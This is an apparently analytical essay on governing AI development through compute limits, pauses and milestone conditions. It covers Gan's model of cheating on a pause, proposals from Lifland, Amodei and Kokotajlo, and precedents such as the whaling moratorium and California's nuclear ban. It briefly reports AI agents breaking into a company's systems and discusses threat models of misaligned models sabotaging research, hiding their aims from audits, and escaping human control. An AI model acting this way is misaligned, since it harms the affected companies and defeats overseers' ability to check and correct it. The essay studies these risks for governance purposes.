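The critic also finds Plan A's effect on privacy alarming, because inspectors could physically read most of what passes through AI data centres in a world where nearly all business and politics runs on AI. The author replied that the plan could work with much more private use than the draft allows, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S.

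Some supporters of Plan S object to raising the limit in steps. One argues that nobody yet knows how to write regulations that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones, so a plan that relies on such judgments year after year needs much better government than people currently have. A halt with the rule "don't train new AI until there is a very strong consensus" would require less of officials, though ending it would require just as much of scientists.

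### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The signatories write that the world may need "the option to buy time" because AI that automates AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

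They ask only that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not say at what level of capability anyone should, or what would have to be true before companies could speed up again.

Deseret News (2026), which counted 1,376 signatures by August, described the letter's request as slowing development until people can ensure that they can control the models. The letter doesn't contain that or any other field-wide condition. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that they don't want a pause.

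The signatories' statements, which Zvi collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, show that they disagree widely. One from Google DeepMind says researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This signatory wants the option of a coordinated slowdown until researchers can test for that, a condition very close to a milestone. Another signatory, from OpenAI, promises to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates".

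Dean Ball, who had strongly objected to FLI's statement, signed this one. He was working at OpenAI by then. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter too soft. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from models hacking companies to machines replacing humanity, and that security measures would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Zvi agrees that the wording is as ambiguous as possible, but thinks this was the right choice because it let so many people sign.

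### Four ways to slow American companies

A week later, Lifland and colleagues proposed four ways for the US government to slow American AI companies. They think the government could start immediately with almost no preparation, and they would begin with the simplest one.

The first is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better.

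The second option sets minimum shares for how a company uses its compute, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so they would check only that the company published nearly all the code and results from the 25%. Few companies would want to use that compute to develop a valuable new training method, since their competitors would get it too.

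But the 5% is a share of a total that keeps growing. If a company's hardware tripled every year, after three years the 5% would be more compute than the whole company has today. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure how capable frontier models are and adjust the shares.

The third option limits which models companies may use to automate AI research. Their best guess is to require that these models finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. They would choose this option or the minimum shares, not both.

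The fourth is a maximum level of risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law would forbid the company to exceed a threshold. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system if a government could run it well, because companies could advance when they had strong evidence of safety and would gain from choosing safer methods. They admit that estimates of risk are subjective, which makes the system easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse.

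Their example of a threshold is 1% existential risk a month. A constant risk of 1% a month adds up to 11% in a year and 70% in a decade. If the threshold applied separately to five companies, and each ran the full risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe within one year would be about 45%. Keeping the ten-year total to the 15% that Kokotajlo expects under Plan A would require a combined monthly limit of about 0.14% for all companies, and no current method of assessing AI risk can reliably distinguish that from 1%.

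None of the four depends on a scientific milestone. The first three apply the same rule to every company, but officials would relax them when better regulations were ready, when capability was growing slowly enough, or as time passed. Under the fourth, each company would be judged separately, so it is a form of licensing. Congress could add a milestone to the first three fairly easily, for instance by cutting the nine-month delay to six months once a published audit method had passed a blind test.

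The think tank IFP proposes that officials set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. Alaga and Schuett had earlier suggested, in *Coordinated pausing*, that developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Both schemes let companies work at full speed until someone finds evidence of danger, whereas milestones would keep compute limited until alignment science advances.

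### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps in cooperation, none of them tied to a level of capability. The first is admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for its competitors. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Governments would help, because some of this cooperation may be illegal today. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. The steps can happen in any order.

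Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks even an extra year or two would make this work much more likely to succeed. The evaluators would have to judge each company's work. The limits in the second step could bind every company in the group equally, but the proposal doesn't specify what scientific results would be needed before the limits rose.

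Pachocki has come a little closer to stating such a condition. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping that companies will slow down voluntarily "until shared safety bars are established". This could mean until researchers know how to make models safe enough, or only until companies agree on a standard. Companies could agree on a standard in a few months without learning anything new about alignment.

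The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What would allow more capable AI | Who has to meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, up to expert level | Approval by national regulators | Each developer |
| Plan A, beyond expert level | Very high confidence in alignment | The whole field |
| Plan S, in the version its rivals prefer | At least three to five years, then gradual growth | The whole field, though no test exists yet |
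| Temporary pause | Better regulations | Nobody; officials decide |
| Minimum shares of compute | Slow enough growth in capability | Nobody; officials adjust the shares |
| Delay on models used for research | The passage of time | Nobody |
| Maximum risk | A low enough estimate of risk | Each company |
| Amodei's second step | Common safety standards | Each company, within shared limits |

### Smaller mistakes, but more of them

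Raising the limit in steps gives people more chances to learn, but also more chances to make a mistake. If governments reach some high level of capability in ten steps, with a 5% chance of approving an unsafe increase at each step, the chance that they approve at least one unsafe increase is about 40%.

Whether raising the limit in steps is worse than a single large increase depends on how much harder the single decision would be, and on how often people could notice a mistake and reverse it before it did lasting damage.

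If the single decision also had only a 5% chance of being wrong, people taking ten steps would have to catch about nine in ten of their mistakes to do equally well. But a panel judging one enormous jump would have much weaker evidence. If its chance of error were 30%, ten steps would be safer as long as people caught at least three in ten of their mistakes. Catching that many seems achievable while models are weak enough for their failures to be visible and limited, as they were in July 2026.

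A step is hard to reverse because models trained under the higher limit will still exist after governments lower it again, and companies and armies may depend on them. A treaty could require developers to keep copies of such models only in monitored data centres until auditors have studied them for a year or two, so that the models could still be withdrawn.

Every successful step also makes the next one harder to refuse. People who warned about the last increase will seem to have been wrong, and companies will have bought hardware for the next. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that companies may have to pace development so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. A government could decide that society had hardened enough mostly because nothing terrible had happened yet.

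One advantage of Plan A's pause at expert level is that the economy would keep growing rapidly without smarter models, so governments wouldn't have to choose between prosperity and caution. People would give up much more under the MIRI limit, so they would probably press harder for each increase.

### The last step

Human experts can check the work of an AI about as good as they are, though slowly. They may not be able to check the work of a superintelligence at all, and if it turned out to be misaligned, there might be no later chance to correct the mistake. So if the tenth step would produce a superintelligence, success in the first nine steps is much weaker evidence about the tenth than success in the first eight was about the ninth.

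Plan A allows for this by putting its long pause just before superintelligence. Some supporters of Plan S think a pause at that point would come too late. They doubt that present methods could control AI as capable as top experts, especially when dozens of companies would have to apply those methods properly for years.

Kokotajlo's hopes for the pause depend on that same AI. He told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast might do it in a few years, if they were aligned and not deceiving anyone. Governments following Plan A would need good evidence that the AI researchers met those conditions before relying on their results. They would therefore need it before the stage at which the plan demands very high confidence in alignment.

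## Whether the science can advance while the limit holds

A compute limit with milestones works only if researchers can meet the milestones before the limit fails. They need enough time and models that show the problems they are trying to solve.

### The circularity objection

Dean Ball complained that researchers might have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether one is safe. A milder version of this objection applies to every compute limit. Suppose some dangerous behaviour appears only in models trained above the limit. Researchers below it couldn't observe the behaviour or test a remedy, so they couldn't produce the evidence needed to raise the limit. The limit would stay in place even if the problem were easy to solve.

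How far alignment science can advance under the limit depends on which models exist when the limit starts. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

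That seems right about 2023, since most of the evidence a certifier could use today comes from models trained since then. But people will be able to make the same argument in 2029, when the models of 2026 may look like bacteria too, so the argument gives a government no way to tell when to stop waiting.

Scher and colleagues avoid the worst of the circularity by leaving the largest existing models in use and allowing enough post-training for safety experiments. Researchers could therefore study models trained with up to a thousand times more compute than any new model. The objection is weak for behaviour that today's models already show, but much stronger for behaviour nobody has seen yet, such as a model hiding its aims from every audit.

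### How close to dangerous AI researchers should go

Daniel Kokotajlo wants researchers to go quite close. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he doubted that humans alone could solve alignment in a decade, and placed more hope in aligned AI researchers that think a hundred times as fast. In three years, each AI researcher would do 300 years of thinking. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that alignment needs that much. But if it needs even a tenth of that, and each idea has to build on the last, human researchers would need thirty years.

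80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the stages of his plan. Developers would first build control systems in which independently trained AIs monitor one another. They would then use interpretability, better data and redesigned training to make expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not guaranteed to be so in every situation. Those AIs would do the research needed for something more reliable.

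Kokotajlo also expects safety to require extra compute. Training with a working alignment method might take ten times as much. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer who used such a method would get a model no more capable than one that others could train with 10^23. Careful developers would be at a disadvantage unless the treaty allowed extra compute for proven safety methods.

Some supporters of Plan S think that what researchers would learn by getting so close to dangerous capabilities isn't worth the risk. One argues that the bottlenecks in the best alignment research aren't things AI does well or soon will, and that getting closer would do nothing to solve the problem of a deal breaking down. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement goes further, arguing that the less compute there is in the world, the better, because the alignment work the commenter trusts, by people such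 as MIRI's researchers, needs hardly any and probably won't need more for decades.

The two sides partly disagree about what alignment research is. If it is mostly theory, a compute limit hardly hinders it, but if it is mostly experiment, researchers need good models to experiment on and could use AI to run the experiments. The best evidence for the second view is a study by Chen and colleagues in which AI agents beat experienced researchers at fixing known alignment failures. But Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they think researchers at leading laboratories might have done better than the people in their comparison.

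AI has proved useful mainly on problems that people already know how to measure, which is roughly what the supporter of Plan S would expect. But researchers have barely started working with the models they have and could probably spend several productive years on them under a limit, so they don't necessarily need stronger ones straight away.

### Who would do the research

Carlsmith calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and thinks automated research helps a lot. Somebody would still have to fund that research, and there is less reason to do so when the condition for lifting the limit applies to the whole field.

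Suppose five companies would each gain $1 billion from a higher limit, and the research needed to raise it costs $2 billion. Together they would gain $5 billion, but no single company would pay for the research. Under licensing, a company that pays for the evidence gets the permission.

A company could keep a better training method to itself and use it to train a more capable model within the limit. It would share the benefits of alignment research with its competitors, so it would have more reason to work on capabilities. If governments left this to the market, a compute limit could easily move researchers from alignment to capabilities.

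A treaty could correct this with a levy on developers, or by requiring each of them to spend a fixed share of its compute on safety research and publish the results. Countries are also tempted to let others do the work. A treaty could require each country to do as much safety research as the other and have inspectors check. In one model of an AI pause, this requirement also makes the agreement last longer.

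### Why an agreement weakens while everyone obeys it

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering.

Gan first works out how quickly the lagging country could catch up if it cheated. That country advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying provides 81% of its progress at first, but there is less to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap with a leader that has stopped.

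During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time.

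Gan works out how much monitoring is enough by assigning each country a value for every outcome. A pause that both countries respect is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the leader catches the other country cheating in time, the leader restarts and both are back in the race. If the probability of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. That equals 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so inspectors need only about a one in three chance of catching a secret programme in time. But the time they have to catch it shrinks as the pause goes on, so the detection rate they need rises from 0.032 a month at the start to 0.067 after two years.

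Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times the monthly detection rate, so neither country would pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months for a 32% chance of catching a secret programme. The time it takes to catch up falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

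If both countries do the same amount of safety research, the pause becomes safer. Gan models this by lowering the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. In the model, the agreement then holds until month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. Cooperation doesn't break down then, because only 4.2 months of the planned pause remain and a cheat would need just as long to catch up. If a cheat started later, the leader would restart on schedule before being overtaken, so Gan's calculation no longer applies.

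### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and the dates move a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Both countries would cooperate until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
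| The time to answer cheating by the leader also shrinks | Month 12.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The country behind has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| A race is as dangerous as in the scenario Gan used to set up the model | Month 10.4, but only from month 6.1 |

In the last row, no amount of monitoring deters cheating at first. If a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the rival knows this. The threat to join the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough.

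Even when the agreement holds, it may offer less protection than governments want. A one-in-three chance of being caught removes the incentive to cheat, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would need a detection rate of 0.19 a month from the start, about three and a half times the highest rate either country would pay for.

Some of Gan's assumptions are probably too pessimistic for a treaty like MIRI's. The cheating country in the model uses its full research programme, but under the treaty inspectors would be watching most large data centres, so a secret programme would have to rely on hidden chips. If those were 1.5% of the country's total, roughly the share that Plan A suggests inspectors might miss, the secret programme's own research would run at about 12% of normal speed, though it could still copy just as quickly. Gan also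 treats overtaking the leader as decisive, although in the example the leader would still be first to reach AI better than any human expert.

Gan also assumes, optimistically, that safety knowledge builds up at a steady rate during the pause, so that a year of research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later level of capability. On this assumption, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, provided the danger ends when the first country reaches the top-expert level. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the chance is still 79%.

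Gan's model assumes that alignment science can advance without larger AI models. If it can't, a pause is worth less to both countries, and they would fund less monitoring.

### Leaving with four months' notice

A country might also leave the agreement openly. Finke based the four-month notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre, though the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months. About seven in ten of the 86 international agreements Finke cites for comparison require longer notice.

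Finke has in mind a limit close to what one large data centre contributes to a frontier run. MIRI's limit is far lower, at 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform that much computation in about a month, and a site for a thousand chips requires much less construction than a large data centre. The outsider could finish before the notice period ended. Members would be safer under a low limit if they kept their larger existing models ready to use, which the MIRI draft allows.

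Four months' notice is probably too short to prepare and audit hundreds of models, so a study that was under way when a major country gave notice might finish too late to influence anyone.

If the agreement has a fixed term, companies that don't expect governments to renew it can spend the final months preparing for it to end. Finke thinks the restrictions might have to cover these preparations too, and would then be harder to enforce.

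### Why the starting date matters

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued progress in training methods, the arrival of new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help. Most of the political obstacles, such as countries refusing inspections or companies lobbying against limits, look easier to undo.

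Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training isn't enough. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone, so governments would have to monitor the chips that run AI, including small clusters.

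Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful one. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, and AI at that level might already qualify. If so, the countries in Gan's example have stopped too late to rely on a training limit alone.

Waiting for better models to study is risky. Each new generation gives alignment researchers more to learn from but also brings the world closer to a model that nobody can contain. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Current models may be good enough for useful research and still weak enough for a training limit to work, but this might not last long.

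Barnett recommends acting early because nobody will see a clear point of no return. Governments could start by tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power remotely instead of buying hardware, neither of which would stop anyone from training a model today.

### What happens when the limit ends

A limit on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. If it ended suddenly, they could use everything they had accumulated at once.

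*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, estimates the effect for Plan A, which holds back training methods while letting the stock of chips grow. It projects that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033, and 100 times as much again by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, a self-improvement process that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day. A country that broke the deal could also start using all the powerful training methods that regulators had banned.

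A long compute limit could end just as abruptly. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's example, companies would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. If methods also improved threefold a year, the effective compute available for a training run would grow about 250,000-fold. The real figure would probably be much lower, since companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train large models on them. But they would still need many chips to serve customers, and most of those could be switched to training.

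How much harm the accumulated chips would do depends on what would have happened without the limit. Forethought points out that if a rapid self-improvement process were 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster could hardly make things worse. If a chip shortage would have prevented that process, and the risk of extinction were only 10%, the accumulated chips could increase the danger a lot.

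A companion paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that a sudden restart can even be safer. After a pause, a laboratory has more compute and passes through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly, so it spends less time exposed to their risks. In the model, an early pause can reduce the total risk even if nobody learns anything from it, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the risk of each advance rising only in proportion to its speed. That seems too hopeful to me, because people need time to notice mistakes. If going twice as fast more than doubles the risk, the faster restart could increase the total risk.

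One remedy is to limit the chips as well. Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first, because governments can easily allow more chips later but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies already depend on. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative to Plan A. He worries mainly that nobody can uninvent a better training method, and that new kinds of AI may be more likely to break existing safety techniques than larger versions of the old kind.

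The case for limiting chips is strong if the agreement is mainly meant to buy time. In Gan's model, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips when the pause began, a secret programme would always need at least 12 months to catch up, so the agreement would not expire for this reason. Better training methods could still shorten that time, since any chips that escaped inspection would become more useful every year.

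### Comparing the two timetables

The table sets estimates of how long restraint could last beside estimates of how long the science needs.

| Source | How long restraint could last | How long the science needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | 1.6 years in the main example, 2.1 with matched safety research | Steady progress assumed |
| Amodei | No estimate | An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk |
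| Kokotajlo | Indefinitely, if countries keep the deal | Probably more than a decade for humans alone; perhaps a few years with aligned AI researchers |
| A contributor to *AI 2040* | 15 to 30 years, with heavy restrictions on the supply of compute | No estimate |
| Scher and colleagues | No end date | Possibly decades; five years may be too short |

If Amodei is right, even a fairly fragile agreement could do a lot of good. If alignment needs decades, no version of Gan's 36-month example is nearly long enough. Supporters of a long halt would then have to show that governments can restrict the supply of chips for a generation, which is much harder than restricting training runs.

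Negotiators don't know which timetable is right, so the first milestone should be something researchers could plausibly reach within about two years using existing models. A blind audit might qualify, but a complete solution to alignment would not. Governments would then have a result to judge while the agreement was still strong, and time to tighten chip controls before the next decision if the audits failed badly.

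## Moratoria and treaties in other fields

Governments have stopped whole activities while they waited for a scientific or technical finding. The closest parallels to a compute limit tied to milestones are a ban on commercial whaling, a Californian ban on new nuclear plants, and a two-year halt to American reactor licences, which is the only one of the three to have ended.

### Commercial whaling

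The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for the countries that belong to the 1946 whaling convention. In 1972 it rejected a proposed ten-year halt to commercial whaling because it preferred to manage each species and stock separately. By 1982 many members had lost confidence in that approach, partly because nobody was sure how many whales were left. The commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season.

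The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required the commission to keep its whaling ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would study how the ban had affected whales, then "consider modification of this provision" and whether to set new limits. The commission therefore acted as its own certifier, advised by a scientific committee. The text didn't specify what the assessment had to find, and members could satisfy the duty to "consider" a change by discussing it and voting no.

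The zero catch limits stayed in place after the deadline. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) lists members' changes from that July's meeting, beginning with new dates for the coming season. Members were still updating the dates eight years later, when the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* (1998) recorded "no modifications" to the zero limits.

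By then the scientists had done most of the work asked of them. Their Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from estimates of whale numbers and records of past catches. It allows no hunting of any stock below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it in computer simulations of a century of whaling, deliberately giving it bad surveys and wrong assumptions to see whether the simulated whales survived. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in 1993 because the commission would not act on this work. The commission accepted the procedure a year later, but decided not to use it until members had also agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Talks on that system reached an impasse in 2006, and the moratorium is still in force.

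The International Whaling Commission's voting rule explains much of why its moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted. A change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast. When 32 countries vote, as in 1982, nine can block a change, which was enough to prevent the moratorium and is also enough to keep it in place. Some members, such as Australia, also oppose commercial whaling however many whales there are, so better evidence about whale numbers was unlikely to change their votes.

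Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. Norway had formally objected, so the moratorium did not bind it under the convention's rules, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and also resumed.

### California's ban on new nuclear plants

California's 1976 condition looks much more like a milestone. According to LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*, the state's energy commission may not certify a new nuclear plant until it finds that there is "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The responsible federal agency must also have approved that technology. The commission must then report its finding to the state legislature, which can reject it. The law exempted four reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, much as the MIRI draft would leave existing models running.

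The energy commission reviewed the evidence early and decided that the technology did not exist. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and it refused in March 1978, according to a paper by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. But the state commission described its decision as advice to the legislature, not a final order, and said it would keep processing applications for new plants.

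A federal district judge ruled against the ban in March 1979, finding that it intruded on an area that federal law reserves for the federal government (*Pacific Legal Foundation v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1979). The Supreme Court upheld the ban in April 1983. According to the summary of the law article *Preemption*, the Court saw it as a legitimate way for a state to avoid economic uncertainty. A utility that built a reactor and had nowhere to send the waste might have to close it early. California would probably have lost if it had defended the ban on safety grounds, because states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants.

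Fifty years after the law passed, nobody has met the condition. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site for a permanent repository, but its funding ended in 2011, and spent fuel is still stored at the plants that produced it.

People now also describe the condition as stricter than the law's wording. The California Energy Commission's *Nuclear Power Reactors in California* (2020) says the ban lasts until the federal government "implements a solution" to waste disposal. The law requires an approved and demonstrated technology, which could arguably exist years before a working repository did. If an AI milestone were similarly open to interpretation, governments could spend years arguing about whether "a demonstrated method" meant a successful trial or routine use by every developer.

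Opponents of the ban have tried to bypass its condition instead of meeting it. One bill would have required state agencies to treat steel storage containers at the plants as a suitable permanent solution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nearly 50-year-old law hamstrings nuclear energy in California*. This would have lifted the ban without changing anything about the waste. The bill died in committee.

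A bill introduced in February 2026 would have dropped the condition for reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By May its sponsors had cut it back to a study, as ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026) describes. The legislature passed that version in August, and the bill tracker GovBuddy lists it as signed (*AB 2647*, 2026). The energy commission has until the start of 2028 to report on what new reactors could contribute (CalMatters, 2026).

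California may lift its ban on new nuclear plants before the condition for lifting it is met. Penn (2026) reports in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. Californian utilities also own part of a nuclear plant in Arizona that sends some of its power to the state. A compute limit in one country would similarly encourage companies to train models abroad, since renting a data centre there is far easier than building a reactor.

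### The halt to American reactor licences

The federal halt also concerned spent fuel, but it ended quickly. For years the NRC had avoided studying spent fuel storage again for each plant by relying on a general finding that the fuel would be safe for decades after a reactor closed and that a permanent repository would be available "when necessary". In June 2012 a federal appeals court struck down the latest version of that finding. It said the agency had to consider what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and look harder at leaks and fires in spent-fuel pools.

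On 7 August 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halted all final licences that depended on the finding "until the court's remand is appropriately addressed". (A remand is a court's instruction to an agency to redo its work.) The condition applied to the whole field, so no operator could escape it by submitting better evidence about its own plant. The agency kept reviewing applications so that it could issue licences soon after the halt ended.

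In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff 24 months to write a new rule on spent fuel storage and the environmental study behind it. The staff published drafts a year later and held 13 public meetings. On 26 August 2014 the commissioners approved the rule and agreed to lift their halt on licensing once it took effect, according to the commission's *NRC Approves Final Rule on Spent Fuel Storage* (2014). The halt had held up 24 licensing actions, including applications for 12 combined licences to build and run new reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage*.

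The study covered storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ended, for a further 100 years, and indefinitely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the effects would not differ much from site to site, so one general finding could cover every plant. It then refused to hear objections on the subject in individual licensing cases.

The NRC wrote the condition for lifting the halt, judged its own study and then lifted it. A treaty would do better to divide these three powers. The NRC's chairman, Allison Macfarlane, disapproved of part of the new rule but was outvoted. The courts still provided an outside check. Several states, a Native American community and environmental groups went back to court, and lost in June 2016. Sentelle (2016) wrote the opinion for the same appeals court that had struck down the earlier rule. According to the summary in Justia's *State of New York v.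 NRC* (2016), the court accepted that the agency had now evaluated the chance that a repository would never open.

Spent fuel was no safer in 2014 than in 2012. California's condition required a technology to exist, while the federal one required the agency to analyse what would happen without it. The agency could therefore meet its condition while California's stayed unmet, although both concerned the same waste. An AI treaty could easily contain a condition of the federal kind, such as a requirement that an international body publish a full assessment of the risks of larger models. Researchers could probably finish one in two years. The assessment would be useful, but if it concluded that nobody could control those models, its publication would not justify raising the limit.

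### Geoengineering

In October 2010 the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a similar condition for geoengineering, meaning large-scale interventions to counteract climate change. They agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an "adequate scientific basis" to justify it and the risks had been appropriately considered. They exempted small, controlled research studies.

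The decision is guidance and isn't legally binding. It sets no standard for an adequate basis and appoints no one to certify that one exists. Members reaffirmed it in 2016, and nobody has declared the condition met. It is the weakest model here for a compute limit, although its exemption for small studies is sensible, because a moratorium without one can prevent the research that would end it.

### How other treaties end

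Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties for precedents and found none that sets criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties run for a fixed term or indefinitely, and mostly deal with what happens when one country wants to leave before the goal is reached.

| Treaty | Stated duration | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Until the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gives notice | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later |
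| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, now indefinite | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members do not recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Nobody has withdrawn, but members accuse one another of violations |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Later agreements replaced it, and the last of them has expired |
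| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | No country with nuclear weapons has joined |

The absence of scientific conditions is unsurprising, since most people who want a ban on biological weapons want it to last forever and have no reason to tie its end to a discovery. A compute limit would also stop people from building useful things, and those people would want to know when it ends. The survey shows that a treaty with milestones would be unusual, but it provides little evidence about whether one would work.

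The Washington Naval Treaty is the closest of these to a compute limit, because it capped the displacement and gun size of ships that nobody had built yet. Navies responded by building the best ships they could within the caps and by spending more on cruisers, whose total number the treaty did not limit. AI developers would do much the same under a limit on the size of each training run. Finke considers the treaty a relative success, but notes that several parties broke it in spirit or outright before it ended.

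Ozone is a more hopeful case. When countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, they were too unsure of the science to restrict any chemicals, so they promised research and left restrictions for later. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol set binding limits in 1987. It also required members to review those limits against the latest science at least every four years, and members used the reviews to tighten the limits. The closest equivalent in a compute treaty is the rule for lowering the compute limit as training methods improve.

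Finke would put the restrictions in place first and use the Vienna approach for the conditions that relax them. An advantage is that governments could see how the limit affected safety research before they settled the conditions. But people who wanted fewer restrictions would then have to persuade everybody else. After 1985, that task fell to people who wanted restrictions, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole helped them. It is hard to think of a single measurement that would help the case for relaxing a compute limit as much.

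### Why only one of the conditions was met

The NRC wanted to issue licences and could do the required work itself. In California, neither the state nor the utilities that wanted to build reactors could provide a national repository. The whaling scientists could produce a procedure but couldn't make anyone use it.

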